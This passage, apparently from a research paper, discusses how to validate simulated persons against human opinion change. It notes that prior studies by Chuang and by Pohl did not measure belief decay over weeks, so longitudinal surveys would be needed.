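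Two studies have already done parts of this test. Chuang and colleagues tested their trained models on groups and topics held back from training, and Pohl and colleagues matched each simulated person to a real one. But the discussions in the first study lasted less than half an hour, and participants in the second gave their final views soon after reading the comments. Neither study measured how belief decays over time, so the human data would have to come from new surveys that follow people for weeks.
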